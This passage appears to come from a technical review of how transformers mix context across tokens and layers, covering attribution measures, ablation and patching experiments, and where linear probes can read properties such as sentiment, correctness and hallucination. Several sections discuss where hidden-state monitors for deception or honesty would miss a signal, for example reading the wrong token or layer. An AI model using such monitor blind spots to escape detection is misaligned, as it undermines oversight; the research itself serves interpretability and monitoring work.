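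### Counting the residual connection

Whether attention and the residual connection really contribute half each is something one can measure. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the vector at position $t$ after the attention step into a part $c_t$ that comes from other positions and a part $o_t$ that comes from position $t$ itself, and defined the context-mixing ratio

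$$r_t = \frac{\lVert c_t \rVert}{\lVert c_t \rVert + \lVert o_t \rVert}.$$

The split is exact, and the result depends heavily on what one includes.

| What the measure includes (BERT-base, 12 layers) | Average share from context |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights and an assumed half for the residual connection, as in rollout | 48.6% |
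| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with normalization | 18.8% |

A single attention step in BERT mostly preserves the vector already at a position. The share mixed in from other positions was higher in early layers than in late ones, and it ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent across individual tokens.

Mask tokens, which stand for the blanks that BERT learns to fill, were an exception to the trend with depth. In the middle and late layers, the ratio was 19 to 30 percent at these tokens, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. Mixing was therefore stronger where the model needed context to predict a missing word. A text generator has to predict a word at every position, so its positions may behave more like BERT's mask tokens than BERT's visible words, but the BERT figures are not enough to establish this.

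The ratio doesn't include the MLPs. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, also objected to how it counts the residual connection. In layer 8, the ratio counts everything that arrives through that connection as the token's own contribution, although it already contains context from seven earlier layers. The ratio measures what one layer adds, so it understates how much context has accumulated.

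### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues proposed to measure mixing by removing a token's contribution and observing the effect. Their method, Value Zeroing, runs a layer twice. In the second run it sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head and leaves the queries and keys alone, so that all the attention weights stay the same. The score is the cosine distance between the two results at position $t$:

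$$C_{t,j} = 1 - \cos\left(h_t^{\neg j},\, h_t\right).$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's normal output and $h_t^{\neg j}$ is its output without token $j$'s value vector. Comparing the two at the end of the layer includes the effects of the residual connection, normalization and the MLP. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the attention weights, and therefore the mixing that the method is meant to measure.

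The researchers tested the score on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne." When "do" is masked, BERT can choose between "do" and "does" only by using "pictures". Value Zeroing gave "pictures" a large share of the score across the layers, whereas raw attention weights highlighted such words less well than random numbers did.

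They also trained probes to predict from the mask token's hidden state whether the deciding word was singular or plural. Across layers, the probes' performance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the Value Zeroing scores, compared with 0.52 for the weights scaled by vector length and 0.10 for raw attention. These correlations are rough because BERT has only a dozen layers. When the team combined the scores of all layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out input words, Value Zeroing again had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.26.

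Value Zeroing measures context mixing one layer at a time, so following a word through the whole model still requires multiplying the scores across layers, as in rollout. It can also miss redundant information. If two words both mark a subject as plural, removing either one may change little. All the original tests used bidirectional models. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) later extended the method to speech recognition models, including ones with a decoder.

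### How much of its own word a token keeps

Brunner and colleagues measured accumulated mixing directly. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients, the same sensitivities that Barbero and colleagues bounded. The share of input token $i$ in the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$c_{i,t}^{\ell} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial h_t^{\ell} / \partial h_i^{0} \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial h_t^{\ell} / \partial h_k^{0} \right\rVert}.$$

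They applied it to BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase collection, averaging 58 tokens per pair. After the first layer, the median share of a token's own word was 30.6 percent. It fell to 14.4 percent at layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12.

These numbers are compatible with the low mixing ratio in each layer, because small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. As a rough calculation, if 81 percent of a vector came from the same position in each of 12 layers, only about 8 percent (0.81^12) of the final vector would come directly from the token's own embedding.

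A token's own word usually remained its largest single contributor. This was true of every token in the first three layers. After that, another word contributed more for some tokens, reaching 18 percent of them in layer 6 and 30 percent in the last two layers, so Brunner and colleagues concluded that strong mixing starts at layer three. The mix was still far from uniform at the end. With 58 tokens, equal shares would be 1.7 percent each, and a typical token kept about six times that much of its own word.

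At every layer, a token's closest neighbors contributed the most context, although distant words contributed a larger share in the later layers. BERT's architecture doesn't impose this preference for nearby words. One exception was the special token at the start of BERT's input, which drew mainly on the words around the boundary between the two sentences. BERT was trained partly to judge from this token whether the second sentence followed the first.

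Gradients measure sensitivity to a tiny change in an embedding, and a hidden state that reacts strongly to such a change may not react in proportion when a different word replaces the original. Mohebbi and colleagues found that gradient scores ranked BERT's layers in nearly the opposite order from their probes, with a correlation of −0.96. But those scores measured how sensitive the model's answer was to a hidden state, whereas Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive a hidden state was to the input, so the same problem may not affect Brunner's results.

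### Mixed but still identifiable

Brunner and colleagues tested whether a token's own word can be recovered from its hidden state, which might be hard if the word makes up only a tenth of the final vector. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and applied it to texts not used for training. For each hidden state, they found the embedding closest to the map's output among the tokens of the same text. They counted the token as identifiable if that embedding belonged to the token at the same position.

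In the last layer, 93 percent of tokens were identifiable, which must include at least some of the 30 percent whose own word was no longer the largest contributor. The task is made easier because the method chooses among only a few dozen candidates and the embeddings also include position. Still, the word's identity remained in a form that a linear map could use.

That form changed with depth. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens in the last two layers, while one trained on the last layer did well on all layers.

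The researchers then tried to recover a neighboring word from a hidden state instead of the token's own. This worked much less well, and it got worse for more distant neighbors and in deeper layers. So although about nine tenths of the measured influence on a final vector came from other words, a linear map recovered those words poorly. A probe for tone or honesty might do better, since a summary of the neighbors can survive when the words themselves don't, but the size of their contribution doesn't guarantee this.

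The same results show why vectors that mix in a lot of context need not contain the same context. In a text of 58 tokens, the vector at token 5 may consist mostly of tokens 1 to 10, and the vector at token 50 mostly of tokens 45 to 55. Each is nearly 90 percent context by the gradient measure, but they share almost none of it. High mixing therefore makes it possible for a response-level state to be encoded persistently, but does not make it likely.

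### How alike the vectors within a text are

A more direct check is to compare the vectors within one text. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, did this for the 12-layer BERT on texts of 128 tokens. For each attention head, they computed the dot product of the output vectors at every pair of positions.

In the early layers, token pairs with a high dot product were spread over the whole text, almost regardless of distance. In the middle layers, nearly all of them were close neighbors. In the last layers, they were farther apart again, but mostly within the same sentence. Each text had about three or four sentences, and the share of similar pairs within one sentence was clearly above chance. One head in the last layer instead matched repeated words across the entire text.

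Similarity between tokens mostly stopped at sentence boundaries, which suggests that the late layers did not give every token a common summary of the text. A sentence-level property might therefore be easier to find at several tokens than a property of the whole response. However, the finding comes from a bidirectional model and concerns the outputs of attention heads, not complete hidden states. Similarity was also measured by dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

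Two tokens' vectors can share a signal even when their cosine similarity is low. If a common component makes up 5 percent of each vector's length and the rest is unrelated, it adds 0.0025 to their cosine similarity. A linear probe can still find the component if the vectors vary little in that direction for other reasons.

High similarity can mislead in the opposite direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2025) studies language models whose hidden states seem to collapse towards a single direction in the middle layers. It proves that one token with an extremely long vector is enough to produce this appearance. If one of 100 vectors has length 1,000 and the others have length 10, the long vector accounts for 99 percent of the total squared length, so the whole set looks almost one-dimensional even if the other 99 vectors have nothing in common.

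Some researchers compare a word's hidden states across sentences, rather than those of different words in one sentence. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) sets out to measure contextualization from the similarity of hidden states, using 800 words, 128 sentence templates and ten models, including the text generators Qwen3.6-27B and OLMo 3-32B. This kind of comparison shows how much context changes a word's vector, but not whether the words in one sentence change in the same way.

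### At which depth text generators mix most

Most of these measures come from work on BERT. For decoder-only models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues described three phases. In the early layers, attention is spread widely and tokens mix broadly. In the middle layers, attention sinks dominate and mixing falls. In the late layers, the sinks fade, and heads that attend sharply to particular positions make selective adjustments. The middle phase begins where extremely large entries appear in the hidden states and ends where they disappear.

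On this account, broad mixing peaks early, which agrees with the higher mixing ratio in BERT's early layers. A late hidden state may still contain the most context, but the broad mixing happens before the last third of the model. Hidden states from the compressed middle layers worked best for tasks that use them as a summary of a text, while next-word prediction benefited from the full depth. A property of the whole response might therefore be easier to find in the middle layers than near the top.

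*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the same sequence in a standard transformer by measuring the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when a head spreads them more evenly. Entropy was high in the early layers, dropped sharply where sinks dominated, and rose again towards the last layers. The middle phase was milder in models with gates on their attention outputs, so the pattern depends partly on the model's design. Like raw weights, entropy doesn't distinguish a head that puts all its weight on a sink, and so mixes in almost nothing, from a head that copies one informative token, because it is equally low for both.

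Specific information can still arrive late. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Mistral models long documents and multi-part questions, where some parts depended on the answers to others. It measured how highly each layer's attention ranked the paragraph needed for each part. The models tended to attend to the paragraphs for dependent parts in later layers, after collecting the information those parts relied on. A property that takes several steps to work out may therefore reach a token only in the late layers, even though general mixing peaked much earlier.

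*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) averaged the attention weights of 4-billion-parameter text generators over heads and layers. As in BERT, tokens attended more to themselves and their near neighbors than to distant tokens, but this difference was smaller for tokens later in the text, so attention is more diffuse at token 2,000 than at token 20. These are raw weights, so they don't establish that the later token takes in more useful information from far away.

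Training can also make models of the same architecture differ. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When more of these documents came from the subject of the question, the models later did better with supporting documents and worse without any. Informative documents also shifted the training updates from the MLPs towards attention. A mixing profile from one model is therefore only a rough guide to another, even if both have the same number of layers.

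### What a contribution carries

All of these measures quantify how much one token contributed to another, but not what information it contributed. If "terrible" in the first sentence of a reply supplies 5 percent of a later hidden state, that 5 percent could carry the fact that an adjective occurred, the topic of the complaint, the angry tone, or some of each.

Mohebbi and colleagues had to train a separate probe to tell that BERT's mask token had received the singular or plural form of the deciding word. Their mixing score would have been just as high if the token had taken in the word's topic instead. The size of a contribution is also a poor guide to its importance. Whether a word is singular or plural is a single yes-or-no fact, and so is whether an answer is honest or a lie. Either fact could fit into a contribution too small to stand out on a map of mixing, while a much larger contribution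 might contain only grammatical information.

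## Interventions: which layers move context and which tokens store it

Researchers change hidden states during a run and check whether the output changes, because measuring how much one token contributes to another does not show whether the model uses the contribution. Such interventions can test the premise that the late layers spread information about a response over all its tokens, and can show which tokens a model relies on for a property such as sentiment.

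### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation removes something from a hidden state. A researcher can set the whole vector to zero, replace it with an average over many texts, or remove a single direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, removing its direction turns the hidden state $h$ into

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

and leaves the rest of $h$ as it was. If the model then does worse, it needed what the ablation took away.

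In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and copies a hidden state from the first run into the second. If the model's verdict on the movie changes, the copied state contained information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. Researchers usually set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does. The other weights then grow. For example, blocking the first of three weights changes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Setting that weight to zero after the softmax gives 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves the contributions of the other tokens unchanged.

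*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies all three to a small model that matches brackets. Probes on the hidden states could read nesting depth and distance, but ablating this information did little harm. Knocking out attention to the bracket the model had to match made its accuracy collapse. Patching the closing bracket's hidden state before the attention step of layer 1 had no effect, but patching it after that step always restored the right answer.

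### Replacing the earlier tokens with noise

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much the upper layers depend on earlier tokens in four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B named the capitals of 194 countries, answered questions by quoting from a paragraph (the SQuAD test), and summarized news articles. Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, added and subtracted single digits.

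The researchers changed the hidden states of every token before the current one at some layer $k$. In the noise condition, they replaced each state with a random vector of the same length or shuffled its entries, and the layers above $k$ used the altered states. In the freezing condition, the layers above $k$ kept attending to the earlier tokens' states from layer $k$. In a third condition, the model skipped attention in the upper layers. The table gives the layer, out of 32, from which each model performed about as well as it did without the change.

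| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2, Mistral, Yi | about 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | 16 | top 10% of layers | never |
| SQuAD | Llama2 | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 30 | never | never |
| Summaries | Llama2 | 20 | never | never |
| Summaries | Yi | top layers | top layers | top layers |
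| Summaries | Mistral | never, but close | never | never |

Noise in the lower layers reduced the models to chance performance. On the capitals task, performance then rose sharply within a few layers as the noise moved to higher layers. If a model still answers "Rome" after noise has replaced the hidden states at all earlier positions in layer 25, the last position must already have held the information needed for that answer.

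Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also patched the hidden state of "France" from another prompt into the position of "Italy" in a question about Italy's capital. The answer changed to "Paris" when they patched in the lower two thirds of the model, but stayed "Rome" when they patched in the top third. The unchanged answer alone would also fit a model that had moved the country to some token in between, such as the question mark, and still had to move it from there to the last token. The noise experiment rules this out for the top layers because it scrambles those tokens as well.

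Some tasks did depend on late attention. In arithmetic, skipping attention reduced performance to chance no matter which layer the skipping began at, perhaps because every digit and sign affects the result. Noise even near the top layers hurt most of the models on SQuAD and the summaries, which require a model to take words from a long text. The evidence that late attention is dispensable is therefore strongest for short facts. Tone or deceptive intent may resemble a short fact more than a passage to quote, but these experiments did not test such states.

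### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined individual layers. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten math word problems, and then ran it again while skipping layer $s$, so that the residual stream passed through that layer unchanged. For each later layer $l$, they compared what it added to the residual stream in the two runs:

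$$\frac{\left\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \right\rVert}{\left\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \right\rVert}.$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at the input to layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same quantity in the run with the skipped layer. If layer 50 normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer 10 shifts that vector by a distance of 4, the score is 0.4.

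To measure a layer's effect on later tokens, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and scored the change only after it. Any change there must have arrived through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. This is a strong result because each score is the largest change over all positions and problems, not the average.

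However, when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers at every position, the late layers affected the model's predictions about as much as the early ones. They concluded that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. The 8-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1 behaved the same way, and so did a version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

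The depth of the boundary varies between models. Qwen3 8B and 14B showed a weaker form of the pattern. In Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, the transfer of information between positions seemed to start only around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar weakness of late layers in models trained on protein sequences, though the contrast was less sharp in ESM3.

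A layer may also seem unimportant in this test because neighboring layers perform the same function. The noise experiments don't have this problem, since they affect every layer above the chosen one, and their results suggest the same conclusion.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced how information moves between tokens in words that the tokenizer splits in two. In Llama2-7B, patching the attention output of layer 1 at the second token closed 53 percent of the gap between runs with the wrong and right first token, and later layers added little. The same patch had about an eighth of that effect for ordinary pairs of words.

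Information about a whole sentence arrives in later layers. In *For What Reason?* (2026), patching attention outputs at the word "so" or "yet" in the early to middle layers could flip a model's answer. Patching them at the last token worked in somewhat later middle layers, and neither patch had a lasting effect in higher layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that interventions in the middle layers caused the largest disturbances downstream. Ablating layers only while the model processed the prompt still affected later steps of its answer.

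### A task that needs late attention

Copying a name from the prompt is an important exception. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base short prompts in which it had to repeat a name mentioned earlier, such as that of a friend called Einstein. They used 100 names and five templates.

Their first experiment used the 50 single-token names and four of the templates. The last position could attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. No other token could attend to the name, so none could pass it on. The model never produced the name with windows in its first half but did with windows in its second half, where the best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery. With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 and rose somewhat near the end.

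The second experiment removed attention to the name only within a window of eight layers. Removing it in the first half of the model caused few or no failures. Failures were most common when the window lay just past the middle or at the end of the model, while a window near layer 24 caused almost none in four of the five templates. For this task, then, two groups of late layers are necessary and sufficient to fetch the name.

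Part of the conflict with the earlier results comes from which layers are counted as late. Layer 20 of 36 is 56 percent of the way up, whereas noise became harmless on the capitals task at 63 to 78 percent. The first group therefore lies below that threshold, and only the group at the end of the model conflicts with the earlier results. The task also matters, because a model that has to name Italy's capital needs some layers to look up the answer after receiving information about the country, while a name in the prompt can go almost directly to the output. That would also explain why late noise did so much damage on SQuAD and the summaries, which involve copying.

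Csordás et al. skipped layers at earlier positions, which tests what those layers prepare for later tokens, whereas He et al. tested what the late layers fetch at the last position. A late layer can fetch "Einstein" from a hidden state that needed no late processing.

The same distinction explains why, on the capitals task, freezing became harmless at about layer 15 but noise only at layers 20 to 25. Between these depths, attention still reads earlier tokens, but further processing of those tokens no longer matters.

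### Context that is already in place

Measures of mixing suggest that late hidden states contain a great deal of context, while interventions suggest that late attention often adds little that the model needs. Both can be true if earlier layers put the context there. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) argues, citing earlier studies, that a token in the middle of a text gradually absorbs a compressed summary of the preceding text, so the later layers don't have to scan it all again.

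The noise results on the capitals task support this for the position that is about to produce the answer. For other positions, *POP* (2026) measured each layer's importance separately for reading the prompt and for generating text. The final layers were critical for generation but almost unimportant for reading the prompt. The paper's method therefore skips deep layers for prompt tokens only, and the models largely kept their accuracy.

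What a late layer adds at a token therefore seems mainly to help predict the next word. Middle-layer states have a second use, because later tokens draw on them. If a response-level state helps predict many later words, training is more likely to make it available in the middle layers than to add it near the top. The residual stream may still carry that state into the late layers and keep it readable there, but interventions of this kind don't show that it does.

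The claim that tokens in the middle of a text hold a summary of everything before them has less support. He and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the name but let it attend to all the other tokens, which had been able to attend to the name. Almost all the model's answers were wrong. The model could retrieve the name from the name's own position but not from the surrounding words.

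Prompts that added a correct description after the name, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, were a partial exception. They produced substantially more right answers, though most answers were still wrong. A wrong description did not help, and "a human" helped very little. Some tokens can store information about a name, but apparently only when their own meaning is closely connected to it.

The surrounding words still mattered for finding the name. When the researchers blocked attention to the name from these words but not from the last position, the model often gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates, it frequently failed to give the name at all, because the last position now attended to it much less. Restoring that attention recovered almost all the answers. The surrounding words had therefore helped direct the last position's attention to the name,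 but they had not stored the information it read there.

The experiment tests only whether the model itself can recover the name from those tokens, so a probe might still detect traces of it there. The results show that a token can attend to information and affect how later tokens use it without storing a copy the model can use.

### Sentiment stored at commas

Sentiment is closer to a response-level state than a name is, because it can describe a whole text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative text. They applied five methods to simple movie reviews built from a template. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so the methods probably found roughly the same direction.

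The researchers then traced how GPT2-small completes such a review with a word like "great" or "terrible". Some attention heads at the last token read the emotional adjective and verb directly. Others read the word "movie" near the end of the prompt, where earlier heads have already written the sentiment. Tigges and colleagues called this the summarization motif. A summary token has little relevant meaning of its own, but the model uses it to store information about the preceding text.

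Commas and periods can play the same role. In one set of stories for Pythia-2.8b, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. The researchers patched in values from a story with the opposite preferences, keeping the attention weights fixed so that the patched tokens received the same attention as the originals. Patching the full phrases, including their commas, reduced the logit difference (the gap between the scores of the two possible answers) by 75 percent. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 percent, and patching only the two commas reduced it by 37 percent.

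Reliance on punctuation grew with distance. When the final part of the story followed immediately, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 10 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 0.63, and with 22 it was 1.15.

The test on natural text used one-sentence movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The researchers kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy before any intervention was 100 percent. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give 50 percent, so a drop to chance would be a loss of 50 points.

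| What the researchers removed | Accuracy afterwards | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions at all tokens | over 99% | under 2% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction at all tokens | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| All information specific to each comma | 81% | 38% | 17% |

The 76 and 36 percent in the paper's abstract are both shares of the same 50 points of accuracy. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowered it by 18, so the commas account for nearly half of the loss. By logit difference, they account for only a quarter of the effect, 18 out of 71 percent. Accuracy changes only when a review's verdict flips, so the two measures can differ, and "nearly half" is the more favorable figure.

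In the last row of the table, the researchers replaced each comma's hidden state with the average over all commas in the dataset. This hurt performance barely more than removing the sentiment direction alone, which suggests that sentiment was most of what the commas contributed to this task. But the model was still 12 points above chance with the sentiment direction removed from every token, so that direction doesn't account for all of its performance.

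All of this concerns the sentiment of text that a model reads, and whether emotion carries over into neutral passages is a separate matter.

### Not every model relies on punctuation

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a single token retains. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the combination. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction was most accurate from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and least accurate from nouns. Because the method combines all layers, it doesn't show which layers hold the information.

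They also deleted such tokens from test questions. Without punctuation, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0 to 41.9 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 38.8 to 35.9 percent on a test with long texts. But deleting tokens also makes a text harder to read, so these results don't show how much of the drop comes from losing stored information.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to judge whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. At each layer, they either zeroed the hidden states of periods and question marks, to test whether they were necessary for the task, or zeroed all the other hidden states, to test whether punctuation was enough.

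Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even in GPT-2, the question mark accounted for most of this effect in the upper layers. The prompts end with a question, so the question mark may matter partly because the model answers from that position, rather than because it is punctuation.

Chauhan and colleagues tested storage more directly by swapping the hidden state at the first period between two prompts, then asking about the other prompt's first sentence. DeepSeek's answer matched the swapped sentence in about 60 percent of cases when the swap was at layer 4 and about 20 percent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information from the first sentence moves into its period during the first four layers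 of GPT-2 and DeepSeek.

Distance may also limit this kind of storage. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that in Mistral-7B, commas, articles and line breaks at least 65 tokens back received about a sixth of the attention that did not go to sinks. This attention matched none of the operations the study had identified, and the useful grammatical tokens were all within 64 tokens. Tigges and colleagues measured the growing role of periods in Pythia with at most 22 tokens of filler, so this growth may not continue over a long response.

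### What one comma holds at different depths

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a comma that the model writes itself, which is closer to the problem of monitoring a response. They mainly used Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer vision-language model. The model sees a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and has to list the letters that appear in one kind of shape, such as stars. To avoid repeating itself, it must keep track of how far along the strip it is.

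The researchers patched the comma's hidden state from one list into a second run that had not yet written any letters. The two runs had different letters and asked about different shapes. The first list had just used the panel that also came first in the second run. If the comma carried the model's progress, the second run should skip that panel without ever having used it. The second run skipped the panel in 91.0 percent of cases when the patch was at layer 20 and in 70.0 percent at layer 21.

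Another version of the experiment tested what form this record takes. The first list had used panels 2 and 4, and the second run had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the record was that two answers were finished, the model would choose panel 3 in the second run. If it was a list of the particular panels used, the model would choose panel 1. If it was that everything up to panel 4 was finished, the model would choose panel 6. With a patch at layer 20 or 21, the model chose panel 6 in about 98 percent of cases, which fits the third possibility. The researchers call this record a cursor.

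The same comma held other information at other layers. Up to layer 7, its state made the second run behave as if one letter had been written, which a comma implies by itself. At layers 13 to 18, it conveyed the number of letters so far. In the first version of the experiment, its state at layers 22 to 28 conveyed which panel to read next, and from layer 30 on, it made the model output the other list's next letter. A detector for the cursor would therefore have to read the right layers as well as the right token.

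The model works out its position again from the letters it has already written, instead of passing the cursor from one comma to the next. Gandikota and colleagues explain that a chain of such updates would soon run out of layers, the same reason Grant and colleagues gave for counting. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the comma's attention to the last letter written, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8 percent of cases.

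The effect also occurred with ordinary photographs. When the comma could not attend to the object just described, the model named that object again in 79.6 percent of cases. Progress through a list is a state that spans the whole response, but the model reconstructs it at particular points instead of maintaining it in every hidden state.

### Stored at a few tokens or spread over all of them

Removing the sentiment direction at the commas caused a loss of 18 points, so the other tokens did not make up for the commas. If every token held an equally usable copy of a review's sentiment, the removal should have done little harm, because the model could have used the other copies. The other tokens may still have held sentiment, since the attention heads may be tuned to read commas.

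A model can retrieve a state stored at a comma throughout the following text. A probe may be able to decode the state at the comma, but not necessarily anywhere else. If a 200-token response has 15 summary tokens and a probe detects the state only at these, a monitor that reads one random token will miss the state 92.5 percent of the time.

Each comma stores a summary of something before it, often just a clause, so even a monitor that reads only commas would not necessarily find a property of the whole response. In the stories about John and Mark, one comma follows a phrase about disliking parties and the other a phrase about loving them, so the two store opposite sentiments within the same text.

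## Probes read at different tokens

To test whether every token carries the state of the response, researchers can train probes for the same label at several positions and compare their scores. The scores would be about equal if every token carried that state, but they often differ considerably, and the best position depends on both the property and the test texts.

### The exact answer token

Correctness is a convenient property to test because it usually depends on a few words of a factual answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of South Carolina, and the model replies that it is Columbia and adds something about the city's universities. "Columbia" is the exact answer, and the rest hardly affects whether the response is correct.

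Orgad and colleagues (2025) probed for correctness at the last prompt token, the last response token and the exact answer tokens. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes did best at the exact answer tokens. A probe at the last prompt token can only predict whether a response will be correct, because all responses to a prompt share that token's hidden states. The last response token can attend to the answer, "Columbia", and to everything after it, but probes still do worse there, so access to the answer is not enough to make its correctness equally decodable.

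A monitor that reads the exact answer tokens must first find them. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, did this without knowing the correct answer, which Wang and colleagues object is required. They gave GPT-4o the question and the response and asked it to copy out the short answer, whether or not it was correct. In a manual check, GPT-4o picked the right tokens 96.6 percent of the time. This method still requires a second language model to find the answer.

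A probe on the exact answer token may still miss information that the token can attend to. Luo and colleagues adjusted the attention from the answer tokens to the question by a learned amount and trained a probe on the result. For Llama 3 8B on a set of real search queries, this raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. Some of the gain may come from the extra trained parameters, but it suggests that the question held useful information that a linear probe could not extract from the normal hidden state at the answer.

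### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule to choose the token. Because models often give the answer in their first sentence, they read the hidden state at the last token of that sentence, which a simple script can find. They compared this position with the last token of the whole response on five question datasets. For each position, they trained a new probe, a small MLP, on 9,000 examples per dataset. They chose the layer using a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, and it was usually in the middle of the model.

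| AUROC for correctness | Llama 3.1 8B, last token | Llama 3.1 8B, first sentence | Mistral 7B, last token | Mistral 7B, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The two models differ because of how they end their answers. The prompts asked for brief replies, and the researchers cut off every response at 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so its two positions were often almost the same. Llama often continued until the limit, repeating itself or drifting to other facts. This extra text, though shorter than 30 tokens, made correctness much harder to decode at Llama's last position.

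The hidden states may not be the whole explanation, because detectors that use only the model's output also improved when they ignored everything after the first sentence. For Llama, the average AUROC of a detector based on the entropy of the model's predictions rose from 0.58 to 0.76.

The extra text can also change which answer the model gives. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", described both as American, and concluded that the answer was yes. A probe at the end of the first sentence reads the model just after "No", while one at the end of the response reads it after "yes", so no single label for the response describes the model's state at both positions.

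A summary has no exact answer token, since an error can occur anywhere in it. On two collections of news summaries, probes at the last token averaged an AUROC of only 0.61 for Llama and 0.77 for Mistral. So a probe at the last token can be poor at detecting a property of a longer text, even though that token can attend to the whole text.

### Inside a hallucinated passage

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examines how detection changes across the tokens of a single hallucination. Snel and Oh computed output signals such as entropy for every token in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with the hallucinated passages marked. The responses came from three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B.

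The first token of a hallucinated passage was fairly easy to tell from ordinary tokens, with an AUROC near 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Passages typically had six to eight tokens. If the AUROC is 0.8 for the first of seven tokens and 0.52 for the other six, it averages about 0.56 across the passage.

Snel and Oh call the later tokens conditional because the model generates them after it has started on the error. For example, a model that wrongly names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone may be uncertain when it generates "Thomas", but it then generates "Edison" with little uncertainty, just as it would in a true sentence about the light bulb.

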